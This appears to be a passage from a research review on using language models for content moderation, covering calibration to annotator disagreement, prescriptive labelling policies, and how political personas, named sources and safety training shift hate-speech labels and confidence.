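The full method was best on all three measures, but its distance of 0.160 is only slightly better than a model could get by ignoring disagreement. On average, 83% of annotators agreed with the majority in this dataset, so a model that always chose the majority label with 100% confidence would have a distance of about 0.17. The higher correlation is better evidence, although it also depends partly on choosing the right label.

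The skill the model learned from sarcasm transferred only partly to offensive posts. Training reduced its distance on those posts to 0.228 but also lowered its correlation from 0.58 to 0.53. A platform that wants such predictions will probably need to collect several labels per post on its own content.

### Whose judgement a score matches

Vote shares also depend on who the annotators are. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, and then asked about their politics and beliefs. More conservative participants gave anti-Black posts lower racism ratings (a correlation of −0.44), as did people who thought offensive speech should be free from restriction (−0.47). The correlation was strongest for participants' scores on a scale of racist beliefs (−0.57).

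But conservatives rated vulgar posts that insulted no group as slightly more offensive than liberals did (0.17). In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, they gave higher offensiveness and racism ratings to posts in African American English. A pool of annotators that leans one way will therefore be stricter about some posts and more lenient about others.

A model's scores can reflect these differences. For anti-Black posts, scores from the Perspective API correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on the racist beliefs scale, and at 0.17 with the ratings of people who scored low. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is only suggestive.

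Suppose that 80% of left-leaning annotators and 40% of right-leaning ones would call each of 100 posts hateful. In a pool with equal numbers of both, 60% would call each post hateful. A score of 60% is calibrated to that pool, but it is 20 points too low for the left-leaning group and 20 points too high for the right-leaning one, and no single score can match both. If the pool had three left-leaning annotators for each right-leaning one, the figure would be 70%, and recalibrating the model to that pool would raise its score even though the posts were the same.

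Bisharat and colleagues found the same limit in a dataset on irony, where men's and women's majority labels differed on 26% of items. Training on vote shares brought a model closer to both groups, but it still matched men's answers better, by about the same margin as before.

One way to avoid this problem is to predict each annotator's answer separately. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a research competition in which this is one of two tasks. The operator can then decide openly how much weight each group gets, but it needs to know which annotator gave which label. The approach can also reduce accuracy. When Muhumuza and colleagues gave a model a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged the results, its confidence when it confused "hate speech" and "offensive" fell from 71% to 50%, but its accuracy on disputed posts also fell, from 58% to 55%.

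The choice of reference labels also affects the measured calibration of current models. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, the same stated confidence in labels for offensive language had an ECE of 0.160 against the human majority and 0.218 against an individual annotator. For hate speech, the figures were 0.111 and 0.163. An ECE for either task means little without a description of who supplied the labels.

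### Labels that follow a written policy

A platform can reply that it enforces a written policy, not the opinions of annotators. The comment in the earlier example, which quoted an insult to condemn it, is permitted under the policy even if 60% of untrained annotators would call it hateful. A model that gave it a 60% chance of violating the policy would match those annotators but be wrong about the policy.

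In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues call labels that record people's own views "descriptive" and labels that apply one specified view "prescriptive". They gave the same 200 tweets to three groups of 20 annotators. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
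|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally find the post hateful | 74% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 73% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

The detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, while a short definition did not help. Much of the disagreement in public datasets may therefore be a poor guide to how trained reviewers would apply a long policy. Röttger and colleagues argue that any remaining disagreement in prescriptive labelling means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. A platform can correct misapplication with training and inadequate guidelines by rewriting them.

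High agreement does not make a policy fair. Whoever writes the guidelines still chooses whose view to enforce. But users and critics can at least read a published policy and object to it, which they can't do with the unstated beliefs of a pool of annotators.

Guidelines also have limits. The annotators of the Instagram comments had instructions with an example for each level of severity and still rarely agreed, although rating severity is harder than making a yes-or-no decision, and the study left out the comments that most annotators thought harmless. In HateXplain, annotators marked the words that justified their labels. When two disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, they had usually marked much the same words, which suggests that they noticed the same things but drew the line in different places. Muhumuza and colleagues propose replacing the two categories with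 a graded scale of harm, but the Instagram results suggest that a scale alone would not bring agreement. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) points out that even experts in criminal law may differ on borderline cases.

More specific questions may help models as well as people. In *Attribute-Based Diagnosis of LLM Alignment With Hate Speech Annotations*, Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026) found that models' ratings closely followed human ratings for explicit features such as insults and humiliation, but moved in the opposite direction for respect and for hate speech itself. Combining the models' ratings of ten features predicted hate speech scores derived from human ratings better than asking the models to rate hate speech directly.

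The policy view fits rules about things a reviewer can check, such as a listed slur, a direct threat or a quotation that the writer condemns. Trained reviewers can agree on a label for these, and the platform can measure ordinary ECE against it. Matching the distribution of answers fits questions about people's reactions, such as how many users would find a post offensive or how strict to make a filter that users can adjust.

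Many policies also contain broad terms such as "dehumanizing", and trained reviewers may still disagree about how to apply them after discussing a post. The most useful confidence score for such a post is the chance that another trained reviewer would find a violation, because it also indicates how likely the decision is to be upheld on appeal. If the posts that reviewers disagree on have something in common, such as sarcasm about a religion, the policy probably has a gap.

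## How political personas and named sources shift labels

Sap and colleagues found that conservative and liberal annotators rate some of the same posts differently. A language model might reproduce those differences and change its label for the same text if it is told to act as a conservative or a liberal. It might also do so if it is told only which party or pressure group the text comes from.

### From 200,000 personas to 400 extreme ones

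*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, from the University of Queensland, is the most detailed test of political personas in moderation. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) first had six open-weight models each answer the Political Compass Test as every persona in PersonaHub, a public collection of 200,000 computer-generated descriptions of people. Responses to the test's 62 statements place each persona on two axes, from economic left to economic right and from libertarian to authoritarian.

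For each model, Civelli and colleagues then selected two sets of extreme personas. One set has 100 personas from each of the four corners of the political compass. The other has the 200 personas furthest to the economic left and the 200 furthest to the economic right.

Three of the models read only text and three also read images. The text models labelled 10,000 posts from Hate-Identity, a dataset of hateful and harmless posts, using the corner personas, and the image models labelled 458 memes using the same personas. The text models also labelled 688 Reddit posts using personas at the economic extremes. These posts attack political groups such as liberals or Republicans, and all are marked as hateful in the dataset.

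The prompts instructed the model to decide whether the persona would consider the text hate speech, and to reflect the persona's "likely values, biases, worldview" and sensitivity to hateful content. A model that changes its label in response is following instructions. The experiment shows how much a persona can change labels when the operator requests it, but provides little evidence about whether a model has a political slant under an ordinary moderation prompt.

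### Steady accuracy, changing recall

Accuracy hardly changed when averaged over all the corner personas. Llama-3.1-70B labelled 78.0% of the Hate-Identity posts correctly without a persona and 78.3% with one. The one clear exception was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small image model, whose accuracy on memes fell from 63.8% to 57.3%.

Recall varied much more between corners. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B. The false-alarm rates follow from the published figures, which imply that about 22% of the posts were hateful.

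| Personas | Accuracy | Recall | False-alarm rate | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian right | 78.9% | 73.8% | 19.7% | 31.5% |
| Authoritarian left | 78.1% | 79.2% | 22.3% | 34.7% |
| Libertarian right | 78.2% | 80.9% | 22.5% | 35.2% |
| Libertarian left | 77.9% | 83.5% | 23.7% | 36.7% |

The libertarian-left personas caught about 210 more hateful posts than the authoritarian-right ones for every 10,000 posts, but also wrongly flagged about 310 more harmless ones. The extra correct flags offset most of the extra errors, so accuracy was only one percentage point lower.

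Accuracy stayed steady across personas in the experiment partly because of the test set's mix of hateful and harmless posts. On a site where 1% of posts are hateful, if the error rates stayed the same, the libertarian-left personas would catch about 100 more hateful posts in every 100,000 than the authoritarian-right personas, but would wrongly flag about 4,000 more harmless ones. Their accuracy would be about 76%, against 80% for the authoritarian-right personas.

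Libertarian-left personas flagged the most content in five of the six models. But in both 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, libertarian-right personas flagged slightly less than authoritarian-right ones, so the pattern is less regular than Civelli and colleagues suggest when they describe libertarian personas in general as more likely to flag content.

The published agreement figures imply that when Llama-3.1-70B played an authoritarian-right and a libertarian-left persona, the two gave different labels to about 9.5% of the posts. But two authoritarian-right personas also differed on about 6.7%, and two libertarian-left personas on about 4.3%. More than half of the label differences between the opposing personas would therefore probably occur with any change of persona, regardless of politics.

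In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) had three models label 500 HateXplain posts using 21 one-attribute personas, such as "female" or "Muslim". In every model, agreement among the political personas was the lowest, or tied for lowest, of the seven attribute groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.81 for gpt-oss-120b, 0.57 for Mistral Medium and 0.52 for Qwen3-32B. For Mistral Medium, no other group scored below 0.83.

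In two of the models, the right-wing persona matched the dataset's labels much better than the left-wing one. All three models tended to rate posts as more severe than the annotators had, with or without a persona, so a persona that makes a model more lenient brings it closer to the annotators. The better match therefore does not mean that right-wing judgement is more accurate. If the models had been too lenient to begin with, the left-wing persona might have matched the labels better.

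### Who is under attack

A persona could make a model more likely to flag everything, or more likely to flag only attacks on one side. The Reddit posts make it possible to distinguish these effects because each post attacks a known political group.

Civelli and colleagues compare left and right personas with an odds ratio. The odds of flagging a post are the chance of flagging it divided by the chance of not flagging it. If left personas flag a share *p*<sub>L</sub> of the posts and right personas a share *p*<sub>R</sub>, the odds ratio is

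$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{p_L/(1-p_L)}{p_R/(1-p_R)}$$

With Llama-3.1-70B, left personas flagged 61.2% of attacks on left-wingers and right personas flagged 41.4%. The odds are 0.612/0.388 = 1.58 and 0.414/0.586 = 0.71, so the odds ratio is 2.23. For attacks on right-wingers, left personas flagged 63.1% and right personas flagged 75.9%. The odds are 1.71 and 3.15, so the odds ratio is 0.54. An odds ratio above 1 means that left personas flag more, and one below 1 means that right personas do. Left personas flagged about 1.5 times as many attacks on left-wingers as right personas did, which is less than the odds ratio of 2.23 because that figure compares odds rather than shares.

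For each pair of odds ratios, the square root of their product measures how readily left personas flag content overall, whoever is attacked. The square root of their quotient (first over second) measures how much personas favour their own side.

| Model | OR, attacks on left-wingers | OR, attacks on right-wingers | General readiness | Own-side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.12 | 1.76 | 1.93 | 1.10 |
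| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.74 | 0.78 | 1.16 | 1.49 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.23 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 2.03 |

The two Llama models show nearly opposite patterns. In the small model, a left persona nearly doubles the odds of flagging an attack, and which side is attacked makes little difference. In the large model, left and right personas are about equally likely to flag posts overall, but each has about twice the other's odds of flagging an attack on its own side. In both larger models, right personas more often flag attacks on Republicans and conservatives, while left personas more often flag attacks on liberals, communists and Democrats.

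Across all targets, Llama-3.1-70B flagged 62.8% of posts with left personas and 50.5% with right ones. This gap arises mostly because well over half of the posts attack left-leaning groups, and left personas flag such attacks more often. It is therefore weak evidence that left personas are more ready to flag posts in general. On a set made up mainly of attacks on conservatives, the right personas would have flagged more.

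Because every post in this test counts as hateful, the shares in the table are recall, and the test does not measure false alarms. Right personas may flag more attacks on conservatives because they detect abuse that left personas miss, or because they flag anything hostile to conservatives. In the University of Queensland's announcement of the study's journal publication, *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026), team leader Gianluca Demartini says that models judged "criticism" of their own side more harshly. The experiment does not support that wording because it did not include ordinary political criticism. Testing the claim would require harsh but permitted posts about each side.

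### Agreement within and across ideologies

Civelli and colleagues also compared the labels of every pair of personas, using Cohen's kappa. Kappa adjusts the observed share of matching labels, *p*<sub>o</sub>, for the share expected by chance, *p*<sub>e</sub>:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Llama-3.1-70B gave about 90.5% of the Hate-Identity posts the same label under an authoritarian-right persona as under a libertarian-left one. Both personas leave most posts unflagged, so they would agree on about 55% by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.8. The table gives the average kappa for pairs of personas that share an ideology and for pairs that do not.

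| Posts | Model | Same ideology | Different ideology | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.010 |
| General | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.856 | 0.828 | 0.028 |
| General | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.878 | 0.840 | 0.038 |
| Political | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.654 | 0.562 | 0.092 |
| Political | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.639 | 0.517 | 0.122 |
| Political | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.583 | 0.414 | 0.169 |

Ideology matters more on political posts, and the gap widens from the smallest model to the largest. The size of the gaps is better evidence than their statistical significance. All of them are significant, but 400 personas form 79,800 pairs, enough to make even a trivial gap significant. The pairs also overlap, since each persona belongs to 399 of them.

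Civelli and colleagues found that personas with the same ideology agreed more in larger models on general posts, but less on political posts. On political posts, the gap between agreement within and across ideologies widened only because agreement across ideologies fell even faster. Larger models seem to distinguish more sharply between individual personas as well as between political camps. The paper concludes that ideological groups become more cohesive as models grow, but this holds only for general posts.

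Some corners of the compass are also less coherent than others. In all three text models, authoritarian-left personas agreed more with personas from at least one other corner than with each other. With Llama-3.1-70B, their kappa was 0.851 among themselves and 0.862 with libertarian-right personas, who sit in the opposite corner.

The evidence on model size is limited. The two Llama models are the only text models from the same family, and Qwen2.5-32B differs from them in more than size. The two Qwen image models also show a wider gap at the larger size, but the smaller one flagged so few memes, between 3% and 6%, that its agreement figures mean little. If size does have an effect, a plausible explanation is that larger models are better at following an instruction to think like someone else. All six models are much less capable than the best current models, which may also differ in safety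 training.

### Why an earlier study found little effect

Eight months earlier, three members of the same group had reported nearly the opposite, that a persona's politics had minimal influence on hate speech labels (Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini, 2025, *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection*). They tested one image model, IDEFICS-3, with about 8 billion parameters, using 60 personas from the four corners of the political compass. On 1,000 memes, average agreement between personas (kappa) was 0.863 within a corner and 0.851 between corners. On 1,000 tweets, most of them harder to classify, it was 0.817 within a corner and 0.806 between corners.

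They then added an explicit political label to the descriptions of 40 personas from the economic extremes. On memes, the left personas agreed with each other (kappa 0.879) about as much as they agreed with the right personas (0.875), so the political labels made little difference.

The later study included the same model and got similar results. Kappa on memes was 0.863 within corners and 0.843 between them, and recall ranged only from 17% to 22%. The two studies are therefore consistent on small image models and memes. The later one reached a different conclusion mainly because it added larger models and posts about politics, and looked at recall and the share of content flagged. Those measures can show that one persona is consistently stricter than another even when the two agree on most labels.

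In the first study, the explicitly labelled personas already agreed more within each side (average kappa of about 0.854) than across sides (0.807) on the tweets. That gap of 0.047 is wider than any in the later study's tests on general posts or memes. Civelli and colleagues noted the gap but judged the role of ideology minor because overall agreement was high.

Familiar test items may also have contributed. IDEFICS-3 was right on 91% of the memes in the first study and 61% in the second, which left out memes that models had probably seen in training. A persona is less likely to change an answer that the model has memorized. But the first study found almost no gap even on memes whose labels were not public, so memorization can't be the whole explanation.

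More recently, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, varying the wording of the personas and instructions. In hate speech detection, political personas had modest effects compared with model size and the group under attack. A political persona seems to have little effect on how models label most hate speech, but a large effect on how they label hostility between political camps.

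### What the Political Compass can and cannot select

Civelli and colleagues positioned each persona politically by how a model answered the Political Compass Test, but Debevc and colleagues found several flaws in that test. They worked out its unpublished scoring rules by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the official website. Only 18 of the 62 statements affect the economic score, while 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. To compensate, the test gives each economic statement more weight, so a few odd answers to these statements can move a persona far to the left or right.

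Selecting the most extreme personas from a very large collection makes the problem worse. With random answers, the economic score has a variance of 3.91, or a standard deviation of about 2 points on a scale from −10 to +10. If a model answered at random for all 200,000 personas, the 200 furthest to the left would still score below about −6. The models did not answer at random, and the results on political posts show that the selection captured real political differences. But some of the 400 personas were probably selected by chance.

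The examples that Civelli and colleagues print support this. One libertarian-left persona is a socialist who argues against free trade, but another is a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball. The authoritarian-left examples include a traditionalist school principal and a young adult drawn to a cult leader, neither of whom is obviously left-wing. Debevc and colleagues also found that most models did not move in the intended direction on the social axis when told to be authoritarian left, which may explain why the authoritarian-left corner was so incoherent.

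Personas without clear politics would dilute the measured effect, so an explicit description of a committed partisan could shift labels further. But the selection deliberately leaves out moderates, who would presumably differ less. The personas also differ in occupation, age and temperament, so a protest organizer and a ruthless fuel broker might judge insults differently for reasons that have little to do with economics.

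A score near the centre is also hard to interpret. Debevc and colleagues averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. With this method, a model that guesses or always picks the first option scores exactly zero on both axes, so it would appear centrist. The wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format also changed the scores substantially. The test dates from 2001 and reflects Western politics, so its centre may not match the centre of opinion in any country today.

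Simulated people also don't necessarily judge as real people do. Yang and colleagues compared personas defined by age and ethnicity with annotators from the same groups, on sentiment and common-sense questions. The personas brought the models' answers little or no closer to the annotators' answers, and sometimes moved them further away. The study had no comparable data on political groups, but its results are a reason not to treat a conservative persona as a substitute for conservative reviewers.

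### Changing only the named source

Platforms have little reason to tell an enforcement model to adopt a partisan's biases, but they may well give it the account name or profile of a post's author. Several experiments have changed only the stated source of a text, though they measured tone, agreement or the strength of an argument rather than rule violations.

The study closest to content labelling is *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024). In it, four models of the time labelled 200 Austrian party manifesto statements on immigration as positive, negative or neutral towards it. A typical statement reads, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy." Each model labelled five versions of every statement, one without a party name and four with a different party's name inserted after "We".

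Naming the far-right Freedom Party made a negative label 17.2 percentage points more likely than giving no party name did. Naming the Greens made a positive label 13.9 points more likely, and naming the centre-left Social Democrats made one 6.7 points more likely. In an earlier experiment with the same task, ten human coders reacted to the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party but not to those of the two centrist parties.

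Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names influence language models more than people. They estimate that naming the Greens increases positive labels by 45.6 points for language models and 22 for people. These estimates come from a statistical model that also accounts for differences between statements, which is why 45.6 is so much higher than 13.9. The comparison between language models and people is more reliable than either estimate alone.

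Some of the shift may be reasonable, because a party's name can be evidence of what a statement means. A promise of an "objective" immigration policy is vague, but a reader who knows it comes from the Freedom Party can infer that it probably means fewer immigrants. In moderation, a party name could similarly help a model recognize a coded insult, but it would also lead the model to mistake harmless posts from people on the right for hostile ones, or to overlook hostility in posts from the left.

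Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of a source's nationality on a larger scale. Four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, such as no named source, "a person from China" or another AI model, for a total of 192,000 ratings. Without a source, average agreement was above 90% for nearly every combination of models. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. The Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner had the largest drop, about 6 points overall and 24 points on international politics.

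Judging by their explanations, the models appear to have lowered their ratings when a view did not fit the person supposed to hold it. DeepSeek gave 85% agreement to a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when the source was "a person" and 0% when it was a person from China, explaining that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China Principle. xAI's Grok 2 gave 95% to a defence of universal public healthcare and 0% when the source was a person from the United States. Germani and Spitale therefore doubt that hostility towards Chinese people explains the result. A model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its rating, but a mismatch between view and source would also explain the American example.

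Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, summarizes an experiment designed to separate a fixed preference for a source from an effect that depends on the text. If a model simply preferred one group, the gap between two groups would be the same whatever they were supposed to have written. Loi gave models opposing arguments under different names and collected 2,976 ratings of argument strength between 0 and 1. GPT-6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, gave these average ratings to two arguments about American AI policy:

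| Argument | Under CODEPINK | Under College Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | 0.281 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | −0.021 |

The national-security argument received a much lower rating when attributed to CODEPINK, a left-wing anti-war group unlikely to make it, than when attributed to College Republicans. The civil-rights argument showed no such gap. A fixed preference for College Republicans would have produced similar gaps for both arguments, so it can't explain this result. The experiment had no version without a source, so it can't show whether one name lowered the rating or the other raised it. GPT-4o showed little sign of the effect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed it on some German and Swiss topics.

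These results are the best available evidence that source names can affect current models, but they do not measure how often a source name changes a moderation label. Rating the strength of an argument leaves more room for judgment than checking whether a post contains a listed slur. Source effects are likely to be largest under broad policy terms such as "dehumanizing", where the model has to infer what the writer meant.

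Removing all source information would not always be right. Loi argues that ignoring the source is itself a policy that needs justification, since who says something can be relevant evidence. For example, a platform might allow people to reclaim a slur used against their own group, and the model would then need information about whether the writer belongs to that group. Party membership would rarely matter under such a rule, so the operator could supply the writer's group membership and leave out the rest.

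### Whether confidence warns of a shifted label

If shifted labels had low confidence, a platform could send them to reviewers without knowing what caused the shift. Civelli and colleagues report only labels, so we can't tell from their study whether the shifted labels had low confidence.

Whether a platform can catch the labels that a persona flips by reviewing low-confidence labels depends, in principle, on calibration. Suppose that a persona lowers the binary logit of every post by 0.8. A post with a binary logit of 0.4, or a 60% chance of violating the policy, would move to −0.4, and the model would label it permitted with 60% confidence. Only labels with confidence below 69% could flip, and their confidence would still be below 69% after the change. A platform that reviewed every label below 70% would therefore review every flipped label.

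Sending low-confidence posts to human reviewers offers much less protection against persona effects when the model is overconfident. Llama-3.1-8B needed a temperature of 9 in Hu's tests, so its logits were roughly nine times too large. If the persona's effect is magnified by the same factor, the same post's logit moves from 3.6 to −3.6. The model goes from 97% confidence that the post violates the policy to 97% confidence that it does not, and no reviewer sees the post in either case.

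When a prompt asks what a persona would consider hateful, high confidence can correctly mean that the persona would very likely object. Calibration cannot turn that confidence into an estimate of whether the post breaks the platform's rules.

The closest experiment on moderation, *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025), gave four small models personas based on the 16 types of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular questionnaire with limited scientific support. The ENFP and ESFP types differ in one of four traits, but Qwen2.5-7B gave different labels under the two personas to 63% of about 20,000 tweets that human annotators had marked as hateful or offensive.

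Under the ESFP persona, the logit for "yes, this is hate speech" was higher than the logit for "no" on every tweet, so the model flagged them all. Under ENFP, the "yes" logit was higher for some tweets and lower for others, and the model flagged only about 37%. The persona changed the probabilities as well as the labels. An operator who saw only the ESFP scores could not have known that changing one trait in the prompt would reverse most of the decisions.

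Stated confidence is even less likely to be a useful warning sign, because a persona can change it directly. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B to answer science questions under different personas. The models stated higher confidence as an "expert" than as a "layman", although their accuracy was similar. They also stated lower confidence as a woman than as a person of another gender. These differences reflected stereotypes about how sure such people would be.

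Other wording in the prompt can have the same effect. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that approving, critical and even irrelevant remarks raised stated confidence and weakened its link with token probabilities. Telling the model to make its stated confidence match those probabilities did not help. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), models with assigned personalities judged the relevance of search results. Some remained highly confident when wrong, while Llama-3-8B was often too unsure of correct answers.

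None of these experiments measured how often models have low confidence in moderation labels shifted by a political persona or a named source, so operators have little reason yet to rely on confidence to catch such labels. Labelling the same post again without the persona or source name is a more direct check, and it works even when the model is certain both times.

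## Safety training, built-in leanings and resistance to framing

Labelling a post again without the persona shows whether the persona changed the label, but not whether the original label was fair. Some people expect models with little safety alignment to judge more fairly, because they think training a model to avoid offensive language makes it label harmless posts as offensive. Zhang and colleagues found some early support for this in 2024: two of their three models, Llama-2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, tended to label harmless posts as hateful. However, they did not test less aligned versions of the same models, so they could not show that safety training was the cause.

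### Heavily and lightly aligned models

In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) tested how well heavily aligned ("censored") models and models with minimal safety alignment ("uncensored") detect explicit and implicit hate speech when prompted with political personas. The censored models had a higher "strict accuracy" (69.0% against 64.1%), and the personas influenced them less. This is evidence against the idea that models with less safety alignment are more impartial judges.

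Some faults had little to do with alignment. All the models had serious trouble with irony, performed much better for some targeted groups than for others, and were so overconfident that their stated certainty was unreliable. A platform could not expect to fix these faults by switching from one kind of model to the other.

In the August preprint, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2025) reported a strict accuracy of 78.7% for the censored models and 64.1% for the uncensored ones. The published version lowers the censored models' score to 69.0% and leaves the other unchanged, which reduces the gap from 14.6 percentage points to 4.9. Neither abstract defines strict accuracy or explains the revision. A different selection of censored models or a different way of counting refusals could explain it. For example, a model that refuses to label 120 of 1,000 posts and labels 690 correctly has an accuracy of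 69% if refusals count as errors and 78% if they are excluded.

Selvaganapathy and Nasim also softened their explanation. The preprint describes safety alignment as "a strong ideological anchor" that makes models resist personas. The published version says only that higher performance is associated with greater resistance. It also uses the term "censorship-as-deployed" rather than "safety alignment in isolation", meaning that the study compares finished models as a platform would find them.

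### What else differs between the models

Finished models can differ in size, age, developer and pretraining data as well as safety alignment, and any of these could affect accuracy. The 4.9-point gap is also small compared with the spread among six instruction-tuned models in Hu's tests, which ranged from 54% to 86% accuracy. Replacing one or two models in either group might therefore have changed the result.

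A better test would start from one base model and train two copies that differed only in whether their training included safety examples. *Two Wrongs, No Right*, a 2026 conference paper, comes somewhat closer. It tested three instruction-trained models with 7 billion parameters on six tweet-labelling tasks. Zephyr missed 72.9% of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged only 3.1% of the others. Mistral-Instruct made the opposite mistake, wrongly flagging 60.4% of the harmless tweets in the hate speech task. Qwen2.5-Instruct also flagged too many tweets.

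Zephyr is built on a Mistral base model, so differences in pretraining are unlikely to explain why it and Mistral-Instruct err in opposite directions. The cause is probably their later training, but that training differed in more than safety. The result still counts against any simple claim that training a model to be a polite assistant makes it flag more content, or less.

The same paper shows that frequent "neutral" labels can be a political error. When judging tweets' stance on abortion, all three models underestimated the share expressing opposition by 24 to 40 percentage points and labeled too many tweets neutral. Prompts that asked for neutrality, stressed safety, removed personal wording or requested step-by-step reasoning did not fix the errors across all three models.

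Evidence on stereotypes also suggests that less alignment does not make models more neutral. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) scored how often models' answers favoured a stereotype, with about 0.5 as the neutral point. Grok-4.1, which the paper treats as less aligned, averaged above 0.82 and rarely refused to answer. Safety-aligned models such as Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini did well on tasks that looked like bias tests but still showed stereotypes on other tasks. Grok comes from a different company, so alignment may not be the only reason for the contrast. If moderation models behave like the safety-aligned models, they could do well on an obvious fairness test and still label ordinary posts unevenly.

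### Resistance is not neutrality

A model's decisions can stay the same under every persona and still favour one side. Suppose a platform tests two models on 2,000 posts that break its rules, half attacking supporters of Party A and half supporters of Party B. The table shows how many posts each model flags.

| Model | Persona | Attacks on A flagged | Attacks on B flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | None | 900 | 600 |
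| Rigid | Supporter of A | 900 | 600 |
| Rigid | Supporter of B | 900 | 600 |
| Flexible | None | 750 | 750 |
| Flexible | Supporter of A | 800 | 700 |
| Flexible | Supporter of B | 700 | 800 |

Both models have 75% recall with every prompt. If the rigid model flags the same posts each time, its flip rate is zero, but it misses 40% of the attacks on Party B's supporters and only 10% of those on Party A's. The flexible model changes at least 10% of its labels when the persona switches sides, but treats the parties equally without one. A platform that never uses personas should prefer the flexible model, although a test of resistance alone would rank the rigid one higher.

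The censored models in Selvaganapathy and Nasim's study resist personas, which makes their labels more stable. An evaluator can't tell from this resistance whether the labels lean left or right, and has to compare error rates on similar posts about each side to find out.

Models may also resist framing more in one direction than in the other. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) measured how political wording changes the stances models express. Averaged across nine models, wording that favoured one side of an issue moved stances by 0.74 points towards that side, while wording that favoured the opposing side moved them by only 0.23 points the other way. The paper suggests that models may respond differently to framing that agrees with their existing stance. Another possible explanation is that any added wording raised the score by about 0.25 points and the framing itself moved it by about 0.5 in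 either direction, which would produce almost the same averages. The study measured opinions rather than moderation labels, but it is a good reason to test personas from both sides, because an evaluator who tried only one side could mistake a model's leaning for resistance.

### When a model has its own idea of the rules

A platform usually wants a model to resist partisan personas but follow a written policy. Both are given as instructions in a prompt, so a model that resists personas may also be harder to correct with a written policy.

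In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) studied how models respond to definitions of toxic content. They use "internalized priors" to mean what a model has learned about a concept before it reads the prompt. To measure these priors, they asked nine models questions such as "In your own words, what makes content toxic?" and used text-comparison software to score how closely each answer matched the official definition in each of six datasets. After controlling for dataset difficulty, models whose definitions were closer to the official one tended to label content more accurately (a correlation of 0.41). Models that could reproduce more of a dataset's text from memory did not tend to be more accurate.

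Giving the models the official definition raised average accuracy on the five main datasets only slightly, from 80.3% to 82.0%. Across prompts that added definitions, examples or both, the models corrected just 34.8% of the mistakes they had made when given only the task name. They corrected 51.8% of mistakes made with a stated confidence of 60% to 70%, but 20.8% of those made with confidence above 90%. An operator who rewrites a policy to stop a particular mistake may therefore have the least success with the confident mistakes that no reviewer sees.

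The definitions affected how the models labeled content. When Casanova and colleagues substituted definitions from other datasets, narrow ones that required an attack on a protected group made the models flag too little, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and broad ones made them flag too much, by 9 to 13 points. The models' average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, and was highest with one of the narrow substitutes. Such high confidence is reasonable if it means certainty about a label under the definition provided, but an operator who has pasted in the wrong policy can't detect the mistake from the confidence scores.

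Mistral-Small-24B was easy to steer toward both right and wrong labels. With one substituted definition, it corrected 73.7% of its earlier mistakes, the highest rate of any model, but it also changed 21.0% of its correct labels to wrong ones, again the highest rate. Its accuracy without a definition was 78%. At those rates, it would gain about 16 percentage points from corrections and lose about 16 to new mistakes, so roughly a third of its labels would change with almost no effect on accuracy.

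This complicates the choice between censored and uncensored models. For a platform whose rules are close to the definition of hate speech a model applies by default, resistance does little harm and protects against stray political information in the prompt. A platform with unusual rules, or a researcher who wants to imitate a range of annotators, may need a model that is easier to influence. Casanova and colleagues did not test personas, so it is unclear whether the same models resist both personas and policies. All nine of their models had been through instruction training, and they note that separating its effects from those of pretraining would require matched models with and without instruction training.

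### Political leanings in training data

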